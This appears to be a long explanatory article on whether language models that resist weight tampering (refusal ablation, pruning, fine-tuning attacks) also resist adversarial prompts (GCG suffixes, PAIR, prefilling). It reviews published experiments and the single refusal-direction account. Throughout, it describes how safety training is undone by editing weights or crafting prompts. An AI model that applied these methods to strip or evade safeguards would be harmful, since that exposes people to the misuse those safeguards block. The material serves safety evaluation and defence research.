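# Robustness to weight edits and robustness to adversarial prompts in language models

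## What an attacker can change: the prompt, the activations or the weights

A language model's robustness is the degree to which its safeguards hold when somebody tries to defeat them. Developers train chat models to answer most requests and to refuse some, such as requests for help with fraud or weapons. An attacker can try to get a refused answer through an input-level attack, which changes only the text the model receives, or a model-level attack, which changes the model's weights or activations. Weights are the numbers that training produced, and activations are the numbers the model computes from those weights while it processes a text. Some papers call model-level attacks tampering.

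A company that runs a model on its own servers mostly faces prompt attacks. A company that publishes the weights also faces attacks that edit them, and it cannot recall the model once people have copied it. It therefore matters in practice whether improving robustness to one kind of attack also improves robustness to the other, and researchers disagree about this. Some argue that tampering tests also give a good idea of how well a model will resist adversarial prompts. Others think both kinds of attack act on the same refusal mechanism inside the network, so protecting it should help against both. Still others treat the two kinds of robustness as separate properties that developers have to work on individually. Most of the experiments use open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters (weights), and the results may not carry over to the largest systems.

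### From prompt to reply

A chat model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Software around the model puts the user's message into a template, with markers that show where the user's turn ends and the reply begins, and splits the result into tokens. The model replaces each token with a long list of numbers, called its embedding. These lists pass through a series of layers. Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta that appears in many of the experiments, has 32. Each layer combines the numbers with information from earlier tokens, multiplies them by its own weight matrices and passes the result on. These intermediate numbers are called activations, and they change from prompt to prompt while the weights stay the same.

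The model uses the activations at the last position to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one token, adds it to the text, and repeats the process for the next. The first few words of an answer therefore become input for the rest.

Safety training comes after the model has learned to predict text. Developers show it harmful requests paired with refusals, or reward it for refusing, which adjusts the weights until its replies to such requests are most likely to begin with a refusal. This does not delete what the model learned earlier about the forbidden subject, though a different family of methods, called unlearning, tries to. An attacker can therefore usually succeed by stopping the model from refusing, without having to teach it anything.

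The part of a language model that makes it refuse requests may be small. In *SoK*, a survey that includes experiments, Zhao, Li and Sun (2025) switched off individual neurons and whole layers and compared a safety judge's verdicts on the replies before and after. In three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, they located the safety behaviour mainly in layers 2 to 12 and found that only 1–2% of neurons had a causal effect on it. A well-known account narrows it further, to a single "refusal direction" in the activations. If refusal is this concentrated in larger models too, that would help explain why modest changes to the weights can switch it off.

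### Where each attack enters

The easiest attacks change the wording of the request. A semantic jailbreak is a readable prompt that hides or reframes what the user wants. People write these by hand, and programs can also generate them by using one language model to propose a prompt and revise it based on the target's answer. Zhao and colleagues cite an earlier explanation of why such prompts work. A model has learned both to follow instructions and to be safe, and a prompt can make these goals conflict. The model has also learned to read many kinds of text that its safety training didn't cover, such as encoded text or less common languages.

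An optimised suffix is a string of tokens, often gibberish, that a search program attaches to the request and adjusts until the model complies. The standard method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), takes a lot of computation. Its default settings require 256,000 forward runs of the model for each harmful request, plus 500 backward runs to compute which token changes would help, according to *Position* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2026), a critique of how researchers evaluate the safety of language models. PAIR, one of the programs that write readable prompts, needs at most 60 replies each from the target, the attacking model and the judge.

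In a prefilling attack, the attacker supplies the first words of the model's reply, and the model continues from them.

The remaining attacks change the model's activations or weights. An activation change adds to or subtracts from the embeddings or activations during a run, with values that need not correspond to any text a person could type. A weight edit alters the stored weights without further training. The best-known edit is refusal ablation, or abliteration, which removes the refusal direction; another is pruning, which sets some weights to zero. A fine-tuning attack trains the model further until the safeguard is gone. This can take very little data. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which ten examples were enough to jailbreak GPT-3.5. The examples need not be harmful, and the paper's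 attacks include further training on ordinary encyclopedia text.

| Attack | What it changes | Level | Least access it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic jailbreak | Wording of the request | Input | Hosted model |
| Optimised suffix | Tokens added to the request | Input | Hosted model to use it; weights of that model or a similar one to compute it |
| Prefilling | First words of the reply | Input | Hosted model that lets the caller begin the reply |
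| Activation change | Numbers inside the running model | Model | Open or leaked weights |
| Weight edit | Stored weights, without training | Model | Open or leaked weights |
| Fine-tuning attack | Stored weights, through training | Model | Hosted model with fine-tuning |

An attacker can have one of three levels of access to a model. With a hosted model, the attacker sends text and reads replies through the company's systems. *INSEP* (Brugere, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a paper that proposes a defence against refusal ablation, lists what the company can do at this level: filter inputs, limit the rate of requests, monitor use and withdraw access. Some companies also offer fine-tuning as a service, in which the customer uploads training examples and the company trains a private copy of the model. This lets the customer change the weights without seeing them, as in the ten-example attack on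 GPT-3.5. With open or leaked weights, none of the company's controls apply, and the attacker can work offline for as long as the computing budget lasts.

What an attacker changes is separate from what an attacker can see. GCG uses a model's weights to compute a suffix, but it changes only the prompt. Zhao and colleagues note that optimised prompts often transfer between models, so someone can compute a suffix on an open model and try it on a hosted one. Conversely, an attacker who fine-tunes a model through a hosted service changes weights they cannot see. "White-box" describes attacks with full sight of the model, so it is not a synonym for "model-level".

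Developers have not always tested their models against attacks that open weights make possible. Meta released Llama 2 and Llama 3 with open weights, but Che and colleagues point out that its published accounts of their safety testing do not report any model-level attacks. The concern now extends beyond small models. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that Anthropic made an abliterated version of GLM-5.3, a frontier open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu. The edit weakened the model's refusals and left it able to do most of its normal work. Anthropic sells access to hosted models in competition with Zhipu, which is a reason for someone else to repeat the test.

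Open-weight models now trail closed ones by roughly three to seven months. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put the best of them 93 days behind on a general index on 3 December 2026. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a lag of six to seven months in cyber skills. Epoch AI, the research group that published Barry's figure, had measured an average lag of four months on its own general index between January and May 2026. It warned that this may be too low, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and closed laboratories do not always release their best systems.

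### Why prefilling is a borderline case

An ordinary user of a chat website cannot prefill the model's reply, because the site's template places everything the user types in the user's turn. Someone who has the weights controls the template and can write anywhere in it. Some hosted services also let developers do this. Prefilling therefore requires more access than a prompt but less than an attack on the weights. It also works differently from most prompts. Safety training acts largely by making a refusal the most likely opening, so an attacker who writes the opening skips the step where that training has the most effect.

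Brugere and colleagues test prefilling alongside four weight edits. They describe prefilling as an attack at inference time, meaning while the model runs, and it is the only one of the five attacks that leaves the weights unchanged. Prefilling belongs with the input-level attacks because the attacker changes text.

The label affects how one interprets results. A defence that does well against all five of those attacks has been tested against only one input-level attack and no semantic jailbreaks. INSEP, the defence Brugere and colleagues propose, includes training the model to refuse after an agreeable opening. If the model then resists prefilling, that training may be the reason, so the result is weak evidence that resistance to weight edits also brings resistance to prompts.

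### Two definitions, and what they leave open

Write $M$ for the model, $x$ for a harmful request, $y$ for a reply, and $h(x,y)$ for a score between 0 and 1 that a judge gives to the harm in the reply. Let $A$ be a set of ways to rewrite or extend the request, and $T$ a set of ways to change the model. Input-level robustness depends on

$$H_{\text{input}}(M,x;A)=\max_{a\in A}\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim M(a(x))}\,[\,h(x,y)\,],$$

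which is the worst expected harm over the allowed inputs while the weights stay fixed. Model-level robustness depends on

$$H_{\text{model}}(M,x;T)=\max_{t\in T}\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim t(M)(x)}\,[\,h(x,y)\,],$$

the worst expected harm over the allowed changes to the model while the request stays fixed. The lower the value, the more robust the model. In both cases the judge compares the reply with the original request $x$. A disguise so thorough that the model answers some other, harmless question has gained the attacker nothing.

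Neither expression has a value until we specify $A$ or $T$. If $T$ contains every possible change, no model is robust, because an attacker could replace all the weights with those of a model that never had safety training. Similarly, an $A$ that contains every possible text includes prompts that spell out the harmful answer and ask the model to copy it. A useful claim of robustness therefore needs a threat model, which is a statement of what the attacker can see and change, and with what resources.

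In the threat model of Brugere and colleagues, the set $T$ contains only weight edits. The attacker holds the weights, has a stock of harmful and harmless prompts and unlimited computing time, and may choose which layer to use and how strongly to edit. The paper scores each defence against the strongest edit that leaves the model coherent. It treats fine-tuning as a separate threat and does not test it, so a model could pass all of these tests and still lose its refusals after a short fine-tuning run.

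An attacker who has the weights can also change the model and then choose the prompt. If the allowed model changes and the allowed prompt changes both include changing nothing, the worst case over such pairs is at least as bad as either $H_{\text{input}}$ or $H_{\text{model}}$ alone. The definitions do not otherwise link the two quantities. A model could score near 0 on one and near 1 on the other, and finding out how often real defences behave this way requires experiments.

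Nobody can compute these maxima for a real model. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are $10^{100}$ strings of twenty tokens, which Che and colleagues observe is far more than the number of particles in the known universe. Evaluators try a handful of attacks and record the worst outcome, which is a lower bound on the true worst case. The same holds for changes to the weights. One successful attack proves that a model is vulnerable, but a model that withstands every attack tried may still be vulnerable to a different attack or a larger budget.

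### What an attack success rate measures

Researchers usually summarise such a test by the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests that the model fulfils under attack, as scored by a judge, usually another language model. The rate depends on details that papers often leave out. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and varied the chat template, the tokens that the search could use and the precision of the stored weights. A careful researcher might have chosen any of these variants. The success rate ranged from 71% to 85%, and dropped to 47% when they left out the system message, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. Rounding the weights to eight bits, with no other change, lowered the rate from 77% to 71%.

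These rates are also cumulative. The judge checked the prompt after every step of the search, and a request counted as broken if any step succeeded. A paper that scores only the final prompt will report a lower rate for the same attack on the same model.

Small samples add to the uncertainty. Common test sets hold 100 to 500 harmful prompts, and Beyer and colleagues found evaluations that used as few as 40. If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 prompts, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from about 42% to 58%. In a test of that size, a ten-point gap between two defences may be due to chance.

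The judge creates another problem, which is more serious for work on model-level attacks. Brugere and colleagues note that a harm classifier passes any reply without harmful content, including gibberish, evasion and off-topic remarks. A defence can therefore seem to protect a model when it has actually damaged it, and an edit that destroys the model can look like a failed attack. For this reason, Brugere and colleagues also measure whether replies are coherent and direct, how much general knowledge the model retains, and how often it refuses harmless requests (over-refusal).

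Terminology in the field is not settled, and two usages can mislead. Beyer and colleagues use "robustness" to mean only resistance to adversarial inputs, and many other papers do the same without saying so. Zhao and colleagues divide defences into "model-level" ones, which permanently change the parameters, and "inference-level" ones, such as filters and monitors, which work while the model runs. These terms describe where a defence is applied, so training a model on adversarial prompts counts as a model-level defence even though it is meant to stop input-level attacks and may do nothing against an edit to the weights.

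### The same question in image classifiers

Researchers studied both kinds of attack in image recognition years before people jailbroke chatbots. They found that changes to an image too small for a person to notice could make a network misclassify it. The main defence was adversarial training, which repeatedly finds the small change to each image that most increases the network's error and adjusts the weights so that the network classifies the altered image correctly. Other researchers studied changes to the weights, including bit flips that an attacker causes in a computer's memory and rounding errors from storing weights with fewer digits.

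Research on the two kinds of robustness developed separately for some time. *Formalizing Generalization and Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations* (2021) describes the theory for altered weights as well behind the theory for altered inputs. Researchers had already proved that adversarial training on altered inputs converges and had bounded how well its results generalise, but the paper reports no known comparable theory for altered weights. Part of the difficulty is that adversarial training is hard to adapt to weight attacks. With images, the attacker's step changes the image and the trainer's step changes the weights, whereas in a weight attack both steps change the weights. The paper calls the problem "not straightforward" and addresses it by bounding the damage the attacker's step can do, then training the model to keep that bound low. Efforts to make language models resistant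 to tampering face a version of the same problem.

Tsai, Hsu and colleagues (2021), in *Non-Singular Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks*, brought the two together, in what they believed to be the first study of simultaneous attacks on inputs and weights. They stated both sets exactly:

$$\mathbb{B}_x(\epsilon_x)=\{\hat x:\ |\hat x_j-x_j|\le\epsilon_x\ \text{for all } j\},\qquad \mathbb{B}_W(\epsilon_W)=\{\hat W:\ |\hat W_{ij}-W_{ij}|\le\epsilon_W\ \text{for all } i,j\}.$$

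The attacker may change each pixel by at most $\epsilon_x$ and each weight by at most $\epsilon_W$. These correspond to $A$ and $T$ above, with numerical limits.

To see how the two disturbances interact, Tsai and colleagues follow them through a network of four layers in which the attacker alters the image and the second layer. Let $z^1$ be the output of the first layer for the original image, $\epsilon_2$ the limit on changes to the second layer, and $\|W\|_\infty$ the largest row sum of absolute values in a matrix. No output of the second layer can then shift by more than

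$$\epsilon_2\,\|z^1\|_1+\epsilon_x\,\|\hat W^2\|_\infty\,\|W^1\|_\infty .$$

The gap between the scores of two classes can change by at most this whole sum multiplied by a single factor, which depends on the weights of the remaining layers.

The term for the weight attack grows with the size of the activations entering the altered layer, and the term for the image attack grows with the weights of the first two layers. A training method can therefore shrink one term without changing the other. Later layers amplify both disturbances alike, so smaller weights in those layers tighten both bounds. The image term also contains the altered matrix $\hat W^2$ in place of the original. Altered weights can magnify the change to the image, and the bound for the joint attack is larger than the sum of the bounds for the separate attacks. These are all upper bounds, so the actual damage may be smaller.

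The experiments used small four-layer networks and MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Tsai and colleagues trained some networks in the standard way, some to withstand altered images, some to withstand altered weights and some with penalties derived from the joint bound. They then attacked images and weights together, at a range of strengths. Networks trained against one kind of change did about as badly as the standard network against the other kind, or worse. The networks trained with the joint penalties kept more of their accuracy across the range.

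This is direct evidence that a model can be robust to input changes without being robust to weight changes, but the setting is very different from a chat model. The attacker in these experiments changes each weight by a tiny amount, whereas refusal ablation removes one specific pattern from many matrices and fine-tuning doesn't limit how much any single weight can change. The failures also differ: the digit classifier labels a 4 as a 9, while a jailbroken language model often interprets the request correctly and answers it.

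## The view that tests of tampering also cover attacks by prompt

Tsai and colleagues' digit classifiers could resist altered images without resisting altered weights, and vice versa. Che and colleagues nevertheless argue that evaluators can learn how well a language model resists adversarial prompts by tampering with its weights or activations, though they don't claim the reverse. If the model keeps its safeguards under tampering, it will probably also keep them against prompts, including ones nobody has invented yet. On this view, even a company that never releases its weights should test its model by tampering with it.

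### Testing beyond expected use

Che and colleagues want language models to have a safety margin, like a building designed to carry several times its expected load. Tests with prompts give only a lower bound on the harm a model can do. Model-level attacks test the safeguards more severely than users of a hosted model normally can. If the safeguards still hold, they may also withstand some attacks that the evaluator didn't think of.

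In *Powering up AI Capability Evaluations with Model Tampering Attacks*, Casper (2025), a co-author of the study, explains why tests of tampering might also cover attacks by prompt. He argues that the harmful knowledge that safety training leaves in place can resurface under either an unforeseen prompt or a change to the model. He cites earlier work in which fine-tuning drew out hidden abilities at least as well as any other method, even when the ability was locked behind an unknown trigger.

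He concludes that resistance to short fine-tuning attacks could be the basis of a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use) for a model with private weights. For a model with open weights, he claims only that such resistance could support an argument that releasing the model is probably no worse than the alternatives already available.

Tampering also takes little computation. In the experiments of Che and colleagues, GCG needed between 5,120 and 25,600 forward runs of the model, and their version of PAIR needed 1,920. Fine-tuning needed between 1 and 16 forward runs and as many backward runs. The runs process texts of different lengths, so these counts are only a rough measure of computation, but the difference is large. The one exception was a prompt written by hand, which took no model runs.

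### The containment argument

Che and colleagues argue for this view by analogy and experiment. A mathematical argument, which they do not give, also supports it and shows what kinds of tampering would guarantee the result.

In the earlier notation, suppose that for every allowed rewriting $a$ in $A$ there is some allowed model change $t_a$ in $T$ that does at least as much harm $h$ on the plain request:

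$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim t_a(M)(x)}[h(x,y)]\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim M(a(x))}[h(x,y)]\quad\text{for all } a\in A.$$

Now let $a$ be the worst prompt in $A$. The matching change $t_a$ does at least as much harm, and the worst change in $T$ does at least as much as $t_a$. Therefore

$$H_{\text{input}}(M,x;A)\ \le\ H_{\text{model}}(M,x;T).$$

A model that stays safe under every change in $T$ then stays safe under every prompt in $A$.

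Unrestricted changes to the embeddings meet this condition. Suppose the attacker controls $n$ positions in the input, the vocabulary is $V$, and each token $v$ has an embedding $e(v)$ made of $d$ numbers. An attacker who types text can fill the positions in $|V|^n$ ways, and each way corresponds to one point in a space of $n\times d$ dimensions. An attacker who sets the embeddings directly can choose any point in that space, including all the points that correspond to text. If $F$ is the expected harm for a given set of embeddings, then

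$$\max_{v\in V^n} F\big(e(v_1),\dots,e(v_n)\big)\ \le\ \sup_{z\in\mathbb{R}^{n\times d}} F(z).$$

This is true of any language model that reads its input through embeddings, and showing it requires no experiment. However, the lengths must match. Twenty free positions cover every twenty-token suffix, but not a page-long semantic jailbreak.

The guarantee also requires that the changes be unlimited in size. Che and colleagues capped how far their embedding attack could move the embeddings, and they applied it to a fixed line at the start of the prompt. Swapping token $v$ for token $w$ moves an embedding by $e(w)-e(v)$. If that step is longer than the cap, the attack cannot imitate the swap, and the guarantee no longer holds.

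The inequality does not follow for a small set of weight edits. Suppose a model refuses harmful requests by two independent routes, and $T$ contains only the options of leaving the model alone or disabling the first route. The edited model still refuses the plain request by the second route, so $H_{\text{model}}$ is near 0. A prompt in an unusual encoding might trigger neither route and get a full answer, which would put $H_{\text{input}}$ near 1. Adding more edits to $T$ makes the inequality hold only if, for each dangerous prompt, one of them does at least as much damage.

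Even when $H_{\text{input}} \le H_{\text{model}}$, an evaluator can measure only a lower bound $\hat H_{\text{model}}$ on $H_{\text{model}}$. This measured result of tampering may be lower than $H_{\text{input}}$, the harm that the worst prompt can cause. Whether it usually is lower is an empirical question.

### Sixty-five models and eleven attacks

Che and colleagues ran their main experiment on unlearning rather than refusal. They applied eight methods for removing hazardous biology knowledge to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. For each method, they saved eight checkpoints, copies of the model at successive points in training. One more model, from the inventors of one method, TAR, brought the total to 65.

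They measured the remaining knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 0.25 and the original model scores 0.70. An attack's success is measured by how far it brings the score back up, so the results are exam scores rather than the usual attack success rates.

The five input-level attacks were GCG, two other programs that search for tokens, a version of PAIR and the handwritten prompt. The six model-level attacks were pruning, limited changes to the embeddings, limited changes to the activations of one layer, and three kinds of fine-tuning. One kind of fine-tuning used ordinary encyclopedia text. The other two used biology papers; one updated all the weights, and the other trained a small set of added weights (LoRA). Each attack had to work on all questions at once, because a suffix tailored to a single question might raise the score by pushing the model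 towards the letter C, without recovering any knowledge.

The table shows results for each method's best checkpoint. MT-Bench rates long written answers, so it detects models that can no longer write fluently.

| Method | What the training does | Exam score, no attack | Best input-level attack | Best model-level attack | MT-Bench (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
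| GradDiff | Raises the model's error on hazardous text while keeping it low elsewhere | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.67 | 0.13 |
| RMU | Disturbs the activations on hazardous text | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| RMU + LAT | Does the same while an adversary perturbs the activations | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| RepNoise | Makes activations on hazardous text resemble random noise | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
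| ELM | Trains the model to imitate someone ignorant of the subject | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| RR | Reroutes activations on hazardous text in unrelated directions | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| TAR | Trains against simulated fine-tuning attacks | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.12 |
| PB&J | Removes parts of the activations that the subject depends on | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.78 |

Prompts recovered little of the missing knowledge, while tampering recovered most of it from every method except TAR. A single training step on harmless biology papers raised the score by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. Those papers did not contain the hazardous material, so the knowledge must have largely survived the unlearning. Che and colleagues describe all their fine-tuning attacks as taking 16 steps or fewer, but their list includes some of 25 and 50 steps.

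For each of the 65 models, Che and colleagues compared the better of the two biology fine-tuning attacks with the best of the five input-level attacks. Fine-tuning did at least as well on 64 of the models, and they do not identify the exception.

This is good evidence that fine-tuning gives a conservative estimate, but the estimate is loose. Except for TAR, the best model-level attack scored between 23 and 40 points higher than the best input-level attack. Under tampering, ELM and the original model both scored 0.71. An evaluator who had only the tampering results would conclude that seven of the eight methods had failed, and could not tell that prompts barely changed RR's score but raised ELM's by 14 points. The methods also rank quite differently in the two columns, with a rank correlation of about −0.15.

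### Which attacks predict the success of prompts

An evaluator may want to estimate how vulnerable a model is to prompts, as well as set an upper limit on that vulnerability. Tampering tests can provide the estimate only if their results correlate with those of prompt attacks. Che and colleagues found this correlation for several of the milder model-level attacks: pruning, fine-tuning on ordinary text, and limited changes to embeddings and activations. The two biology fine-tuning attacks provided the upper limit.

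They also used principal component analysis to find the few combinations of scores on all eleven attacks that account for most of the differences between models. Three combinations explained 89% of the variation. Casper takes this as evidence that the attacks exploit some of the same mechanisms inside the model.

Other results from the same data suggest that models have more than one kind of weakness. The first component separates the two biology fine-tuning attacks from all the others. Input-level attacks had correlations of 0.78 to 0.97 with one another, while model-level attacks had weaker and more varied correlations, both with one another and with prompts. Che and colleagues infer from the weaker correlations that tampering and prompts work through different mechanisms, and they give this as a reason to run both kinds of test. Three dimensions are few for eleven attacks, but a single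 tampering score could replace prompt tests only if there were roughly one dimension.

To test whether tampering adds anything for an evaluator who already has prompt results, they tried to predict each model's worst result under input-level attack from its results under a few other attacks. They left out all the models from one unlearning method, fitted the prediction on the rest, and repeated this for each method. With three attacks as predictors, adding model-level attacks to the pool raised $R^2$ from 0.77 to 0.82. An $R^2$ of 1 means a perfect prediction, and one near 0 means a prediction no better than always guessing the average.

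Part of that gain may come from how Che and colleagues made the comparison. They reported the best set of three attacks from each pool, and the larger pool contained every set in the smaller one, so its best result could not be lower. Five input-level attacks give 10 possible sets of three, and adding six model-level attacks gives 165. Che and colleagues suspect that the gain is an underestimate because the two strongest input-level attacks, GCG and AutoPrompt, work alike. Their results had a correlation of 0.88, so one predicted the other well, but a new kind of prompt attack might resemble neither. When they predicted average results instead of worst ones, adding tampering attacks did not consistently improve the predictions.

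The predictions also weakened when the subject of the test changed. Che and colleagues used a separate measure of dangerous biology skills from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. They subtracted the part of that measure that a model's WMDP-Bio score already predicted, then tested whether tampering results could predict the rest. Results from pruning and from fine-tuning on ordinary text helped somewhat, while those from other attacks helped little. Tampering may therefore reveal something about new attacks on the same knowledge but not much about other dangerous skills.

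### Stronger prompts and models trained to refuse

The ceiling matters most for attacks that the evaluator has never seen. AISI supplied one for the unlearning experiments. The co-authors from AISI knew how it worked, and the other co-authors had no access to it. Fine-tuning matched or beat this attack on 60 of the 65 models. Pruning and fine-tuning on ordinary text still predicted its success, though less well than they predicted the success of familiar attacks.

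Che and colleagues do not name the five exceptions. They would be a serious problem for this view if all five were late checkpoints from one promising method. Early checkpoints would matter less, because they have lost little of their knowledge, and a prompt that outperforms fine-tuning on them is weak evidence about safeguards.

They then repeated the work on nine existing models, all variants of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using an automatic judge to score how far each one complied with harmful requests. Eight had been trained to refuse such requests, and the ninth, Lexi-Uncensored, had been trained to comply with everything. Fine-tuning matched or beat the five ordinary input-level attacks on all the models except Lexi-Uncensored. Three components explained 96% of the variation, which means less with nine models than with 65. The success of tampering did not reliably correlate with the success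 of the five input-level attacks, but nine models would be too few to establish a correlation.

The original Llama model in the table also breaks the pattern, since the best prompt brought it to 0.75 and the best tampering only to 0.71. It has had no unlearning, and Lexi-Uncensored has been trained not to refuse. A likely explanation is that fine-tuning works by undoing suppression, so it has little effect where nothing is suppressed, while a prompt can still help a model make better use of what it knows. If so, these two exceptions don't weaken the view much. But they do show that prompts can have effects that a given set of model changes doesn't reproduce, as the containment argument would lead one to expect.

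Tampering did not set a ceiling for Cascade, the strongest input-level attack in the refusal experiments. Cascade is a private program from the company Haize Labs that spreads its attempt over several turns of conversation. Tampering results correlated with Cascade's on the nine models but did not tend to exceed them. The comparison was somewhat uneven, because Che and colleagues gave the tampered models a single turn, and those models might also have done worse in a long conversation. An evaluator who wants a ceiling on multi-turn attacks should probably test the tampered model over several turns.

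### How far the evidence reaches

All of these models descend from one model with 8 billion parameters, and Che and colleagues acknowledge that others may behave differently. The 65 checkpoints are also not independent tests, since eight successive copies from the same training run have much in common. Che and colleagues make the same point about their correlations and decline to treat the p-values as formal tests. If the checkpoints were independent, one failure in 65 would imply, with 95% confidence, a failure rate below about 7%. If each of the eight methods counts as a single test instead, even no failures would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 31%.

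The input-level attacks may also have been weaker than a determined attacker's. Che and colleagues gave GCG at most a tenth of the default budget that Beyer and colleagues report for a single request, even though its suffix had to work on every question. They also changed PAIR, which normally writes a new prompt for each request, to produce one suffix for all of them. They had a good reason to require attacks that work on every question, but the record of 64 out of 65 is a comparison with these restricted attacks, and real attackers can fit the prompt to the request.

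The six model-level attacks tested by Che and colleagues did not include refusal ablation. The only weight edit was pruning, and the ceiling came from fine-tuning, so a model that survives ablation has not passed the test that produced these results. An evaluator therefore cannot infer from them that a defence that withstands weight edits like those studied by Brugere and colleagues also resists semantic jailbreaks.

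TAR is the only method in the table that held up under tampering, so it should be the best test of whether resistance to tampering brings resistance to prompts. Its exam score was 0.29 under the best input-level attack and 0.36 under the best model-level attack. Both scores look excellent, but TAR scored only 0.12 out of 1 on MT-Bench, compared with 0.78 for the original model. Che and colleagues report that the TAR models often struggled with basic fluency. Such a model may fail a biology exam because the training damaged it generally. A short fine-tuning attack would then have to repair the model before it could recover any biology knowledge.

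But poor fluency cannot be the whole explanation. GradDiff scored almost the same on MT-Bench (0.13), yet fine-tuning brought its exam score back to 0.67. TAR's training seems to have made the knowledge harder to recover in a way that GradDiff's did not. The table cannot show how much of this was useful protection and how much was a different kind of damage.

TAR also had almost no influence on the correlations, because Che and colleagues weighted each model by an unlearning score:

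$$S=\frac{(\text{fall in exam score})-(\text{fall in general ability})}{0.70-0.25}.$$

The denominator of the unlearning score is the difference between the original model's exam score and the score expected from guessing. General ability is an average of three tests in which MT-Bench counts for half. TAR's exam score fell by 0.42 and its general ability by 0.38, so its unlearning score was (0.42 − 0.38) / 0.45, or about 0.09. RR scored 0.96. This weighting keeps broken models from distorting the analysis, but it also means that the correlations come almost entirely from models that don't withstand tampering. The study includes no fluent unlearned model that resists tampering, so it offers no direct evidence about how such a model would handle adversarial prompts.

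Later evaluations can at least make this damage easier to see. *TamperBench* (2026), a toolkit for running many tampering attacks and defences consistently, measures both how harmful a model's replies are after an attack and what the model can still do. The choice of ability test matters. TAR scored 0.54 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge, compared with 0.64 for the original model, so an evaluator who relied on that exam alone would have thought the damage modest.

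Casper wants developers to make resistance to tampering a central goal, but that could make the test less reliable. Most of the methods that Che and colleagues studied did not train against fine-tuning attacks, so the result of a short attack may fairly indicate how thoroughly they removed the knowledge. A developer who trains against the test can improve the result without removing more of the knowledge. For example, a defence might make the first few steps of fine-tuning unstable, so that a short attack fails. The model would then pass the tampering test but remain open to jailbreaks, because a prompt involves no training.

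Che and colleagues did not test for this, and there are few models to test it on because, according to Casper, the most resistant models so far withstand fine-tuning on only dozens of examples. An evaluator could reduce the risk by keeping some model-level attacks secret from the developer, as AISI did with its prompt attack. It would also be sensible to run both kinds of attack on each new type of defence before using one as a substitute for the other.

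## The view that both kinds of attack act on one refusal mechanism

Casper suspected that adversarial prompts and tampering exploit some of the same mechanisms inside a model, but the experiments he drew on did not identify one. Other researchers think they have found one, a signal in a chat model's activations that triggers refusal when it is strong. In their account, refusal ablation deletes this signal and jailbreak prompts weaken it, so a model that has learned to refuse without it should resist both attacks.

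### One direction in thirteen models

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on harmful and harmless instructions and recorded its activations at the end of the prompt, just before the reply begins. If $h(x)$ is the list of activations in one layer for prompt $x$, the refusal direction is the difference between the two averages:

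$$r=\mathbb{E}_{x\ \text{harmful}}[h(x)]-\mathbb{E}_{x\ \text{harmless}}[h(x)].$$

Each layer yields its own candidates, and Arditi and colleagues kept the one that controlled refusal best. Let $\hat r$ be $r$ scaled to length 1. The number $s(x)=\hat r^\top h(x)$ then measures how strongly a prompt activates the direction, and we can call it the refusal signal. Ablation subtracts it and leaves the rest of the activations as they were:

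$$h'=h-\hat r\,\hat r^\top h.$$

Removing the refusal direction throughout the network largely stopped the models from refusing harmful instructions, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones, including a request to list the health benefits of yoga. Arditi and colleagues proved that a one-off edit to the weights has exactly the same effect as removing the direction from the activations during every run, so the two methods are versions of the same attack.

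The edit worked about as well as strong prompt attacks on some models. The edited Qwen 7B complied with 79.2% of the harmful requests in HarmBench, a standard test set. The prompt attack GCG reached 79.5% on the same model, but it had to compute a separate suffix for every request. The edit barely changed general ability. Llama-3 70B scored 79.9 on the MMLU exam before the edit and 79.8 after.

Llama-2 7B behaved differently. After the edit, it complied with 79.9% of requests without a system message, but only 22.6% with its default system message. Anyone who holds the weights can leave the message out, but the result suggests that a model can still refuse when it can no longer represent the refusal direction.

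All 13 models are transformers, but newer work has also found the refusal direction in other architectures. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) examined models of about 7 billion parameters that carry information between tokens differently from transformers. They fitted a map from a transformer's activations to those of another model and used it to transfer the refusal direction. Removing the transferred direction from the second model raised attack success about as much as removing that model's own refusal direction, and far more than removing a random one. The result was weaker for one of the architectures, but it suggests that the direction is not specific to transformers.

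### What jailbreak prompts do to the signal

Arditi and colleagues also took a single optimised suffix that bypassed refusal in Qwen 1.8B and appended it to 128 harmful instructions. The signal along the refusal direction fell to about the level seen with harmless instructions. A random suffix of the same length left it high.

Arditi and colleagues traced the drop in the refusal signal to the eight attention heads that contribute most to it. Attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. These eight normally attend to the harmful instruction, but with the optimised suffix in place, they attend mostly to the suffix. Arditi and colleagues stress that they studied only one suffix on one small model.

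In *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* (2024), Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues extended the test to three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and four kinds of prompt: GCG suffixes, PAIR prompts, handwritten jailbreaks and AutoDAN, a program that evolves readable prompts. They averaged the changes that successful attacks made to the activations. The average change pointed away from the refusal direction far more than chance would explain.

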